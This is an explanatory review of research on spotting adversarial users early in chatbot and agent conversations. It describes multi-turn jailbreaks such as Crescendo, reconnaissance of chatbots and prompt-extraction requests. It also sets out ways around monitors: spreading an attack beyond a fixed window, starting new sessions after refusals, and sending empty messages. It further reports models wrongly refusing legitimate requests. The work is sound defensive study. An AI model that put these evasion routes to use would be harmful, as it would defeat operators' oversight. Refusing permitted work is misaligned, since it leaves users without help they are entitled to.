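# Detecting adversarial users from the first turns of a conversation

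## What early detection is meant to catch

Early detection of adversarial users means monitoring a conversation with an AI chatbot or agent and raising an alarm within the first few exchanges if the user seems to be trying to misuse the system. An agent is a chatbot that can also act, for example by sending email or running code. An adversarial user tries to make the system do something forbidden by its operator, the company or organisation that runs it and sets its rules. Getting a system to break its rules through wording alone is called jailbreaking. Operators look for signs such as a vague opening message, quick jumps in what the user asks the system to do, and automated warnings that accumulate within one conversation. The main difficulty is that all of these also occur in ordinary use.

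A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) counts turns this way, but *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) counts the message and the reply as two turns. So "an alarm at turn six" can mean the sixth exchange or the third, depending on the paper. A session is one continuous conversation between a user and the system, and the opener is the user's first message in it.

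### One message and a whole conversation

The simplest attack puts the forbidden request in a single message. A filter that classifies each message as it arrives has a fair chance of stopping this attack, because the message contains all the information needed to classify it.

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to reach a forbidden result through several messages, each of which looks acceptable alone. The best-known pattern is Crescendo, which researchers at Microsoft described in 2024. The user starts with harmless questions, then asks for slightly more than the last answer gave, using the system's own replies to justify each step. According to Microsoft, this usually takes fewer than ten turns. Ozmen and Majumdar ran automated Crescendo attacks against four models with a limit of eight turns, and the successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average. A monitor that needs ten turns to produce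 a score would be too late to stop any of these.

Microsoft's standard filters could not at first detect Crescendo, because no single message was a threat and keywords did not help. The model under attack also had little to react to, since each request followed naturally from text it had just produced. Microsoft then gave its existing detectors the prior conversation as well as the newest message, and it reports that this alone significantly reduced Crescendo's success, though it gives no figure.

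Re-reading the transcript at every turn is one way to bring in history. Another is to keep a running record. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, call a filter stateless if it judges each input afresh, and stateful if it carries something forward. Their own monitor turns each new message into a list of numbers, *e*, and then updates a stored state, *h*:

*h*(now) = *f*( *h*(one turn ago), *e*(now) )

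The function *f* is a small neural network that has learned what to keep from earlier turns and what to drop. A final classifier takes both the state and the newest message, so a blatant request still triggers an alarm by itself. A stateful monitor can also be much cruder, such as a counter that goes up by one whenever an automated check finds something suspicious.

Detectors do not always do better with more history. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four general-purpose models and safety classifiers either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and three did worse. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, fell from 0.51 to 0.42 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many attacks a detector catches with how often its alarms are right. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to long harmless preambles, which dilute the signal.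 The result is compatible with Microsoft's experience that some history beat none. But an attacker can get around a fixed window by spreading the attack over more turns than the window holds. The comparison also comes from a vendor testing its own product, on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

### Safety over a long conversation

The most direct evidence on why an operator should care about later messages, even when the system refuses the first, comes from *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on two harmful prompts, one asking for specialised medical advice and one about weapons construction. A second copy of the same model played the attacker, instructed to keep pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4 then labelled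 every reply safe or unsafe.

In the short version, each side wrote two alternative messages at every turn, producing a tree of 2,048 complete conversations, and they built ten such trees for each model and prompt. In the long version, they sampled 2,500 single-path conversations for each model and prompt. They measure length by "depth", the number of messages after the opener, so depth 11 is the system's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first.

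| Model | Harmful prompt | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safe-response rates fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at depth 11 (the sixth reply) and 15–44% at depth 101. In every row, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total drop had happened by the sixth reply, so an early alarm would have to come within those six replies.

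Salmani and Lewis also used the classifier to label the attacker's messages. It rated them safer over time, while the system's replies kept getting worse. A filter that judged only the newest user message would therefore have had less evidence of an attack as the replies deteriorated. Salmani and Lewis point out that an attacker can still pursue a harmful goal through indirect wording in messages rated safe, so this does not prove that accumulated history causes the decline.

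The study is a self-described proof of concept. Two prompts cannot show how common the decline is across forbidden requests, and the models are small by current standards. The attacker was a program, so the results don't reflect human attackers losing interest. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later percentages describe how a system behaves when it may already have produced one, not the chance that it produces its first. All the figures depend on one automated judge.

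### Who is at the other end

In that experiment every user was an attacker. A real monitor meets at least four kinds of people, and their transcripts can look alike.

An attacker intends to use the forbidden result, while an authorised tester sends the same sort of message with the operator's permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does. Many people also do this kind of testing, known as red teaming, informally. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed dozens of people who attack language models and defined the activity as manual, "limit-seeking" and "non-malicious".

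Other users jailbreak out of curiosity, without permission but with no harmful plan. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users about their reasons for jailbreaking. Similar shares of the sample cited exploring the system's limits (14.2%), entertainment (13.4%) and getting specific information (13.2%). People may not report their own misbehaviour accurately, but if these answers are even roughly right, a good deal of jailbreaking is done out of curiosity or for fun.

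The confused user has an ordinary need but does not know what the system can do or will allow. They ask vaguely, are refused, and rephrase the request. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports that 66.3% of 95 respondents said a chatbot had refused a request they thought legitimate. The sample is small and self-reported, and the paper warns that the figure does not estimate any filter's error rate, but it does suggest that such refusals are common. Rephrasing after a refusal is also a recognised attack strategy, and Hu and colleagues' training data includes 4,657 examples of it.

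By the definition above, the curious user who jailbreaks for fun is adversarial during the attempt. The tester would be too without the operator's permission. The operator has to decide in advance how to count both, because that determines whether flagging them is a correct detection or a false positive.

### Intent, attempt and success

In research datasets, the label "jailbreak" can refer to hostile intent, an attempted attack, or a successful attack, in which the system produced something forbidden. A session can involve any combination of these. A curious user may attempt an attack and succeed without hostile intent, while a user with hostile intent may spend three turns on harmless preparation and leave without making a visible attempt.

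Studies differ on which they label:

- Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, label the user's behaviour. Their data are 158 conversations between medical students and a simulated patient, and "jailbreak" covers a student who becomes unprofessional or tries to steer the system off its task. Two annotators marked each message.
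- Ozmen and Majumdar label success. All 7,525 of their conversations are attacks, 69.6% of which worked, and their classifier separates the ones that worked from the ones that failed. There are no ordinary users in the data, so the results cannot show how well the method tells an attacker from anyone else.
- Hu and colleagues note that some datasets count attempts and others only successes. In their own training set a conversation is a jailbreak if the system gave harmful content under manipulation, and safe otherwise. Read literally, an attacker whom the system refused every time belongs with the safe conversations.
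- Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, set intent aside because it is hard to measure reliably in real data. They sorted 2.2 million real conversations with an automated toxicity score. If both user and system were toxic they recorded a successful jailbreak (36,288 conversations), and if only the user was, an unsuccessful one (73,941).

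The toxicity rule is workable at that scale, but it is only a rough proxy for jailbreaking. It would probably label a conversation as normal if the user escalated patiently and politely until the chatbot gave dangerous instructions in courteous language, and as a failed jailbreak if the user merely swore at the chatbot. The source of a conversation is no better as a proxy. Creo and colleagues read a sample from two hacker events and a site for sharing wild chats, and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the system could do, which the researchers think was likely preparation for a later attempt.

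A jailbreak can also succeed only partially. For one dataset in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), three people judged each of 400 exchanges as failed, partially successful or successful, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Their agreement was good (0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The attempt is usually the most practical label for early detection, because a success by definition comes too late and intent rarely shows in a transcript. But an operator who reads that a detector "catches 90% of jailbreaks" has to find out whether the number refers to intent, attempts or successes.

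### Counting hits and false alarms

A monitor flags a session when the session's score, or some simple rule, crosses its alarm threshold. The table below shows what happens when it flags some of 1,000 sessions. The figures are invented, and the share of adversarial sessions is high to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
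| Ordinary sessions | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the share of all sessions that are adversarial: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of adversarial sessions that get flagged: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of ordinary sessions that get flagged: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged sessions that are adversarial: 80 of 125, or 64%.

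People often mix up the last two. More than a third of the flags here are wrong even though the false-positive rate is 5%, because that rate is a share of ordinary sessions rather than a share of flags. Recall divided by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is 16 here, so a flag is 16 times as likely in an adversarial session as in an ordinary one.

Precision drops as attackers become rarer. Hu and colleagues report a recall of 92.1%, a false-positive rate of 2.8% and a precision of 95.9% on 14,038 conversations, of which 41.7% were jailbreaks. Ordinary services are unlikely to have anything near that share, so the precision figure does not carry over to them.

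AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random adversarial session above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the score ranks 81,000 of them correctly.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly in deployment if the harmless conversations used to test it were unrealistic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector that separated human-written multi-turn jailbreaks from synthetic harmless conversations, but concludes that anyone deploying such a detector must first calibrate it on realistic harmless conversations.

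### The order of work

A monitor runs automated checks on the conversation at each turn. Whenever a check finds something suspicious, the monitor stores a warning log, which records what the check found and at which turn. A scoring rule then combines the warnings into a session score, a running measure of how suspicious the session looks so far.

The operator then sets a threshold τ. Hu and colleagues define the early alarm time as the first turn *t* at which the score reaches τ, and treat it as infinite if the score never does. The detection delay is the number of turns that pass before the flag. Lowering τ shortens the delay and catches more attackers, but also flags more ordinary people. Their headline results come from conversations complete up to the last user message, so they do not measure early warning.

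Each flag needs a response, ranging from putting the session on a watch list to ending it. Finally, a human reviewer reads the flagged sessions and classifies them. These classifications become the labels used to measure the monitor's performance and adjust the score, so reviewers need to know from the start whether they are marking intent, attempts or successes.

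## Choosing warning signs from the opening turns

Predictable Dialogs, a company that lets customers build their own chatbots, has published an account of one session that it treats as the start of an attack. The user configured a bot to answer questions and add plans to a calendar, then typed "I would like to order". The user did nothing else, and the rest of the account is supposition about what they would have done next. The company also assumes there was an attack when it credits the bot's tool permissions with stopping it.

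A harmless shopkeeper could have sent the same two inputs. A baker, for example, might set up a bot to answer questions about opening hours and put collection times in a calendar, then test it by typing what a customer would type. Customers say "I would like to order" without saying what, because they expect to be asked "What would you like?" The message could look like a probe for abilities the bot lacked, since it had no ordering function, but the baker may simply have forgotten to add one. Capterra's software directory entry *Predictable Dialogs Software Pricing, Alternatives & More 2026* describes the platform as a way to put AI agents on websites and WhatsApp without coding knowledge. People without that knowledge are likely to make many mistakes of this kind.

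### The ninety-second claim

Predictable Dialogs supports its interpretation with telemetry, the records its software collects automatically. It claims that every suspicious session produced at least three warning logs within ninety seconds of the first vague request.

It does not give the number of sessions. If there were four, "every" would mean very little, because a pattern that occurs in only 47% of such sessions would still appear in all four about one time in twenty. With 300 sessions, the same reasoning would put the true rate at 99% or more.

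It does not define a warning either. If a failed tool call counts as one, and the software automatically retries failed calls, then a single request to order from a bot that cannot take orders might produce three warnings in a few seconds. The ninety-second window adds little because it measures elapsed time rather than how much the user did. Since the clock starts at the first vague request, the statistic excludes hostile sessions that contain no vague request.

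The claim may also be circular. If the company called a session suspicious because it had produced several warnings, then every suspicious session produced several warnings by definition. To rule this out, someone would have to classify the sessions without seeing the warning logs.

The most important missing figure is how often ordinary sessions produce three warnings just as quickly. Without it, nobody can tell whether the pattern is a good sign of an attack or normal on the platform.

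### What a single sign is worth

The likelihood ratio makes this comparison for a single sign just as it does for a flag. It is the share of adversarial sessions that show the sign divided by the share of ordinary sessions that do. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless, however many attackers show it. The Predictable Dialogs claim gives at best the numerator. Even if all its suspicious sessions really were adversarial, the claim would be compatible with a ratio of 50, if one ordinary session in fifty also produced three quick warnings, or a ratio of 2, if half did.

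The ratio multiplies odds, not percentages:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 0.10% of a service's sessions are adversarial, which is odds of 1 to 999, and that 30% of adversarial sessions and 20% of ordinary ones open vaguely. The likelihood ratio is 30/20 = 1.5, so a vague opener raises the odds to 1.5 to 999, or a probability of about 0.15%. In 100,000 sessions, 30 of the 100 adversarial ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 ordinary ones would open vaguely. An operator who acted on vague openers alone would therefore bother 666 ordinary users for every attacker flagged. A clear opener has a likelihood ratio of 70/80, or 0.875, so it lowers the probability only to about 0.09%.

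A single sign would need a likelihood ratio of 111 to raise the probability that a user is an attacker from 0.10% to 10%. If 30% of attackers showed the sign, no more than 0.27% of ordinary users could show it. Few things people do in their first messages are that distinctive, so monitors add up several signs, which has its own problems.

The 30% and 20% are made up because we found no measurement of how common vague openers are in either group. The closest figure is for greetings. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from users who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Conversations about greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, against 3.13 for tutoring, so people who only say hello mostly leave at once. But a conversation that starts with "hi" and moves on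 to a recipe would presumably be counted under cooking, so these averages are little help in estimating how common vague openers are.

An operator who wants to measure vagueness needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. One option is to call an opener vague if the system must ask a question before it can choose a next step. "I would like to order" is vague by this definition. The first message of a Crescendo attack often is not, because a harmless question about history can be specific. A warning sign based on vagueness would therefore miss patient attackers who open with a clear question.

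### Measuring a shift in requested capabilities

In a capability request, the user asks the system to use, reveal or extend a power such as reading a calendar, sending email or running code. "The user's requests escalated quickly" is too vague to count, but an operator can measure several of the behaviors it describes.

The easiest warning sign is the number of distinct permissions the user has asked the system to use, divided by the number of turns so far. Another is how quickly the user's requests move from answering questions to taking actions. The operator can score each request 0 if it needs only general knowledge, 1 if it needs stored data, and 2 if it changes something outside the conversation, such as by making a booking or sending an email. The operator can then count the turns the user takes to go from 0 to 2.

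Distance from the bot's stated purpose is harder to measure. The usual method is to have software turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The distance is then

*d* = 1 − cos(message, stated purpose)

where the cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way and 0 for two that have nothing in common. A message that closely matches the purpose therefore scores near 0 and an unrelated one near 1.

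In two invented sessions, a hostile user and an innocent one talk to a repair firm's assistant, whose stated purpose is to answer questions about repairs and book visits. The hostile user asks for help without saying what they need, then asks what is in tomorrow's calendar, requests the names and phone numbers of the customers booked in, and tells the assistant to email the list to an outside address. The innocent user also starts by asking for help, then asks whether there is a free slot tomorrow, books it, and requests an emailed confirmation and a copy of their last invoice.

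| Turns 1 to 4 | Hostile session | Innocent session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New permissions requested | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Permissions per turn by turn 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Highest level so far | answer, read, read, act | answer, read, act, act |
| Distance from purpose (invented) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |

The innocent customer requests more permissions and reaches the acting level a turn sooner. Only the distance distinguishes the two sessions, starting at turn 3, and the distance values are made up. The real gap could be much smaller, because the hostile requests use many words, such as "customer" and "calendar", that fit the firm's purpose well.

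The sessions differ mainly in whose data the user wants and where they want it sent. An operator can include this in the count by treating "read my own bookings" and "read other customers' records" as separate permissions, and doing the same for "email the account holder" and "email anyone". In both turn 3 and turn 4, the hostile user then asks for something no customer is entitled to, which the innocent user never does. This is a better sign than speed, but it only works if the assistant knows who the account holder is.

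Research on real use gives more reasons to distrust speed as a warning sign. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study of more than a million conversations. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to perform a task (56% among work messages), and 11% expressed something without asking for either. Most of the requested tasks, such as drafting a letter, probably needed no tools, so the figures do not show whether users moved from reading to acting. They do suggest that a monitor should not treat a switch from questions to instructions as escalation.

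Ordinary users also ask for things that the system cannot do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) searched the replies in 450 labelled WildChat conversations for phrases such as "I don't have access to", and found at least one in 138 conversations (30.7%). The sample over-represents such conversations, so 30.7% is not a rate for programmers in general. In one conversation, a user asked for web scraping (automatically collecting data from websites), and the model refused because it said scraping is unethical, although the actual obstacle was that it had no internet access. An automated check that relied on the model's stated reason would record this as a forbidden request.

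There is weak evidence that the path of a conversation contains some information this early. Ozmen and Majumdar scored attacks by the geometry of the conversation and reached an AUROC of 0.61 using only the first two turns, compared with 0.70 using all six. But those figures measure how well the method separates successful attacks from failed ones, not attackers from ordinary users. None of these studies measures how fast attackers or ordinary users escalate from reading to acting when the assistant has tools.

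### Questions about the assistant itself

Some attackers may start by finding out what kind of system they are talking to. Akamai calls this AI reconnaissance and sells a product, Firewall for AI, that it markets for detecting it. Its red team put simple questions to public chatbots on more than 170 websites, all from a list of the 500,000 most popular domains, with dozens in the top 100,000. The team chose only chatbots built with outside vendors' products, reasoning that professional vendors are more likely to include protections. Each question was a single message with no build-up or trick wording.

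| Question about | Prompts that succeeded | What the successful replies contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Supported tasks, scope, examples |
| What it may not do | 40% | Categories such as internal systems or legal advice |
| Searching documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All confirmed that it could |
| Automatic intake from ticketing or documentation systems | 56% | 37% of these claimed to support it |
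| Access to private or confidential data | 73% | None admitted to having any |
| Acting through connected tools | 45% | 24% of these admitted that it could |

In a smaller group, asking for a list of tools produced one, or something like one, in 50% of cases.

A prompt could succeed by getting the answer "no", so the success rates need careful reading. Questions about private data succeeded 73% of the time, but no assistant said it had any. Questions about tools succeeded 45% of the time, and 24% of those successes disclosed an ability to act, which is about 11% of all replies. The corresponding figure for automatic intake is about 21%. The 85% success rate for basic abilities covers assistants that explained what they were for, which most operators want them to do.

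Akamai calls its results a lower bound, since a persistent attacker using several messages would probably learn more. That is reasonable for how much assistants disclose, but the team did not go on to attack the assistants, so the study does not measure how much the disclosures help an attacker. The study also tested assistants, not users, and gives no figure for how many ordinary visitors ask "What can you do?", so the likelihood ratio for that question can't be calculated. It could easily be close to 1, because the question is a natural first one for anyone who opens a chat window on an unfamiliar website. A visitor who asks within four turns about the assistant's limits, its document store, its intake from support tickets and its tools gives more reason for suspicion, though a business customer deciding whether to buy the same chatbot might ask all of that too.

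The only available estimate of how often people ask questions of this kind is old and comes from a biased sample. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted ChatGPT prompts that people had shared on Twitter, and 132 of them (2.0%) asked about the chatbot's technical workings, including its limitations. People share the exchanges they find amusing or striking, so the proportion in everyday use may be quite different. Even so, at an attacker prevalence of 0.10%, people who ask such questions out of curiosity would vastly outnumber the attackers who ask them.

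A request for hidden instructions is a more direct warning sign. Operators usually give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, and an attacker who obtains it can look for gaps in the rules. Innocent users also ask for it out of curiosity, to learn why the system just refused them, or, if they are developers, to check that their own bot has loaded the right text. We found no measurements of how often users make these requests.

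Attempts to override the instructions are a little better documented. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a list of words and phrases to find what it calls coercive hostility, which covers jailbreak overrides and demands. This appeared in 1.14% of first user messages and 0.53% of second ones, then rose gradually to 0.74% by the twelfth. The paper attributes the higher rate in first messages to some users arriving with a prepared text and pasting it in straight away. That makes the first message the best place to look for this kind of attack. The category also includes people who are just bossy, so 1.14% is not the share of users who attempt a jailbreak.

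Prepared texts tend to be long, but so are many ordinary requests. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) searched 3.2 million WildChat conversations for questions about security and privacy, and found that the longer prompts were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests, or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. A monitor that measured only length would flag a programmer who pastes in 200 lines of code along with the attackers. The search found 14,727 security and privacy prompts, about one for every 217 conversations, and a check that reacted to security vocabulary would flag many people who only wanted to protect an account.

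### Rewording after a refusal

Attackers and confused users both reword a request after a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests models on conversations in which a harmful-looking request has a harmless purpose. Its simulated users sometimes explain the purpose when they ask again, and sometimes rephrase the request without adding context, in words an attacker could also have used.

A user's reaction to a refusal is the best-measured of the early signs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied these reactions in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations. A language model classified 3,046 user messages sent after a refusal and 2,000 sent after the system complied. Of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% escalated with jailbreak-style tactics such as invented personas, manipulation or threats. The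 jailbreak-style share after compliance was 6.5%.

The ratio of 20 to 6.5, about 3, is not a likelihood ratio, because it compares reactions to two kinds of reply rather than two kinds of user. The sample also covers only conversations whose first message had registered at least slightly on an automated moderation check, on platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and it leaves out everyone who gave up after the refusal. Within this sample, a rule flagging every retry after a refusal would have flagged 78% of the people who wrote anything more.

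Chance affects this sign too. Kireyev's method relies on the same model sometimes refusing a request and sometimes granting it. Vicuna-13b, an open-weight model, refused a request for a violent gangster-style speech in one conversation and accepted the identical request in another. Two users with the same intentions can therefore get different scores because only one of them had a refusal to react to.

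The measured refusal rate depends on the model and on how refusals are identified. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) grouped similar replies to find refusals, which made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat. Kireyev, who had a language model label each reply, found between 6.3% and 21.8% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, depending on the model, and between 1.9% and 5.7% in ordinary WildChat traffic. The studies drew different samples, but the size of the gap suggests that they also defined refusals differently. If an operator switches to a more cautious model or a different refusal detector, the number of retries in the logs will probably change even if the users stay the same.

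A monitor that looks at one conversation at a time will also miss many retries. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) linked each of 275,635 story requests from WildChat to the most similar earlier request. When they found an earlier version, it was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. Users sent the same text again within two hours for 17% of the sensitive requests that were refused and 8% of those that were answered. So even users who repeat a request word for word often just want another version of the story.

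Among users who repeated a refused request both ways, starting a new conversation also worked better, getting past the refusal 28% of the time, compared with 7% in the same conversation. Persistent users therefore have a good reason to leave the session where their warnings are accumulating. In 83.1% of the families of related requests that contained a jailbreak prompt, the first request was already a jailbreak prompt, so in story-writing at least, people seldom turn to jailbreaking in response to a refusal.

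Operators should be wary of counting rudeness together with retries. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of user messages at the first turn to 1.25% by the twelfth. The rise also appeared within a fixed group of conversations that all lasted at least twelve user turns, so hostile users staying longer cannot fully explain it. The paper attributes the rise to frustration. A check for hostile language will therefore flag people the system has annoyed, some of them by wrongly refusing their requests.

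### Claimed authority and message timing

Attackers sometimes claim to be the developer, an administrator or a police officer, hoping the system will relax its rules. But such claims are often true. A bakery owner testing a new bot might write "I'm the owner, show me today's bookings," and a nurse asking about a dangerous dose may mention the job to explain the question. None of the log studies above measured how often attackers or ordinary users claim authority.

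Scoring the text of a claim is a poor method when the operator can check the claim itself. If the owner's account has a login, an ownership claim from a session that isn't logged in is at least unverified, and the system can ask the user to sign in. A login can't confirm some claims, such as being a nurse, so the monitor has only the user's statement, which anyone could type.

Timing is hard to interpret, although it seems more objective than other warning signs. Messages that arrive faster than a person could type them suggest a script, which could belong to an attacker or to a developer testing their own bot. Ordinary users can produce the same pattern by pasting text from a document or clicking suggested replies. A long pause is no easier to interpret, because the user may be planning the next step or may have been interrupted.

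We also found no figures on how often suspicious timing occurs. The closest evidence is in Kireyev's data, where 41% of the messages that WildChat users of one GPT-3.5 version sent after a refusal were empty, compared with at most 5.5% for every other model. An empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. Empty messages after a refusal are easy to detect and sometimes work as a jailbreak, but those sent by accident look the same in the logs.

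Operators could fairly easily measure timing from their own records. Researchers who rely on public data have fewer options. WildChat includes timestamps, which Deshmukh and colleagues used to put related requests in order, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has neither timestamps nor user identifiers. Even with timestamps, someone would have to decide which sessions were hostile without relying on timing.

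## Combining warnings into a session score

Most warnings from the opening turns are too weak to justify a flag on their own, so a monitor has to combine them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for danger that builds up across acceptable messages. Methods range from counting the warnings to having a language model reread the whole conversation. All of them depend on what the monitor stored earlier in the session.

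### What a useful warning log holds

The table shows one possible warning log for the hostile repair-firm session described earlier, at the turn where the user asks for other customers' phone numbers. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 14:02:31 | Time windows, and ordering events across sessions |
| Session and turn | Session 8812, turn 3 | Counting by turn, and measuring detection delay |
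| Check and version | "Other people's data" rule, version 4 | Separating changes in users from changes in software |
| Score | 0.6 | Giving strong warnings more weight |
| Triggering text, or a pointer to it | Pointer to the third user message | Human review, and finding duplicates |
| Capability requested | Read other customers' records | Tracking what the user is after |
| System's response | Refused | Telling attempts from successes |

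The version of the check that raised a warning is easy to leave out of the record and hard to reconstruct later. If the number of warnings doubles in a week, the operator needs it to tell whether the users changed or someone updated the check. The system's response is also needed to assess the next turn, because rewording a request is a warning sign only after a refusal. Storing a pointer to the transcript instead of copying the user's words leaves only one copy to protect and delete, but the pointer becomes useless once the operator deletes the transcript.

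The monitor should also keep the scores of turns that produced no warning. A check with a limit of 0.7 logs nothing for four messages that score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the session score can't include them. The log should show a tool call and its automatic retries as one event, so that the retries don't inflate the session score.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a monitor for government chatbots and maps it to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. The catalogue has separate controls for choosing which events to log, deciding what each record contains, and reviewing the records. The monitor also keeps a running record of the information the chatbot has disclosed in the session. That record could reveal a user who is collecting individually harmless pieces of forbidden information, whom a list of warnings might miss.

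### Counting warnings within a window

The simplest session score is the number of recent warnings. For example, an operator might flag any session with three warnings in its last five turns. *Methods of Deferred Sentencing in Testing the Fraction Defective* (Anscombe, Godwin and Plackett, 1947) applies the same idea to factory inspection, studying schemes that treat several defective articles in quick succession as a sign that quality has deteriorated.

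Counting warnings takes little computation, and anyone can check the count. If an ordinary user has a 5% chance of triggering a warning on each turn, and warnings on different turns are independent, the chance of at least three warnings in a given five turns is about 0.12%.

But a count ignores how strong each warning is. Scores of 0.71 and 0.99 each count as one warning, and a score of 0.69 counts as none. The rule also misses warnings that are spread out. A session with warnings at turns 1, 4, 7 and 10 never has three within five turns, so the rule never flags it, although four of its ten turns looked suspicious. A wider window catches sessions like this one, but it also flags more of the ordinary ones.

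Counting by turns at least avoids a problem with windows measured in seconds, where someone who stops for lunch returns with a clean record.

### A trust counter

A counter that can recover lets a user make up for a warning by behaving normally. In Patil's simulation each session has a trust level between 0 and 4. Detected manipulation costs 2 points, and a benign turn restores 0.5:

after detected manipulation: trust = max(0, trust − 2)

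after a benign turn: trust = min(4, trust + 0.5)

Two detections in a row take a fully trusted session from 4 to 0, and the user then needs eight benign turns to get back to 4. Patil made trust faster to lose than to gain so that an attacker can't easily build it up before asking for something forbidden. The ceiling of 4 also helps, because fifty polite turns raise trust no higher than eight turns do.

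How well this works depends on how often the underlying detector fires. If it fires on a share *q* of the turns, the average change per turn, ignoring the limits at 0 and 4, is

0.5 × (1 − *q*) − 2 × *q*

which is zero when *q* is 0.2. Ordinary users therefore drift towards full trust if the detector wrongly fires on fewer than one in five of their turns. Attackers drift towards zero if it fires on more than one in five of theirs. Patil proves a general version of this condition, and it does not ask much of the detector.

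The counter misses attacks in which most turns look acceptable. If the detector flags one turn in eight, the user regains 3.5 points for every 2 lost, and trust returns to 4 before each new detection. The simulated rule also subtracts 2 points for any manipulation, mild or severe, although Patil's general formula allows a larger loss for stronger evidence.

In the simulation, trust averaged 3.89 in 150 harmless multi-turn conversations, 0.03 in 40 Crescendo attacks and 0.28 in 30 slower attacks that gradually changed the topic. Patil generated both the attacks and the harmless conversations, so the wide gap mainly shows that the scoring arithmetic works when the detector is accurate. The detector caught 70% of harmful requests that Patil had written in the style of JailbreakBench, a public test set, but 47% of the actual JailbreakBench requests.

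Patil tracks a risk level alongside the trust score. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises with topic drift, resemblance to known attacks, escalation and detected manipulation. A risk level above 0.5 triggers closer monitoring, and one above 0.7 triggers an alert. A clearly benign turn lowers the risk level by only 0.03, so undoing a rise of 0.36 takes twelve such turns. Each turn that raises the risk level also adds 0.03 for every manipulation detected so far, so old warnings keep counting against the user.

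The risk level flagged all 70 of the Crescendo and slower attacks and at most one of the 150 harmless conversations. The full simulation, which combined four types of check, wrongly flagged 21 of those 150 conversations (14%), even after a step designed to reduce false alarms. Its overall false-positive rate was 2.9% because it flagged none of the other 570 harmless cases, nearly all of which were single prompts from public test sets. A separate check for statistically unusual conversations accounted for most of the false positives.

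### A cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the scores themselves rather than turning each one into a yes or no. After every turn the monitor calculates

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

where *x* is the suspicion score of the new turn and *k* is an allowance that it subtracts each time. Turns that score above *k* push the sum up and turns below *k* bring it down, but never below zero. The monitor flags the session when *S* reaches the alarm level.

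The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 in the paper *Continuous Inspection Schemes*. According to *SPC slides 7*, from a course on quality control, a limit on each individual reading works for large, sudden changes but ignores recent history. Page's method keeps a running total, which can detect a small, persistent change much sooner.

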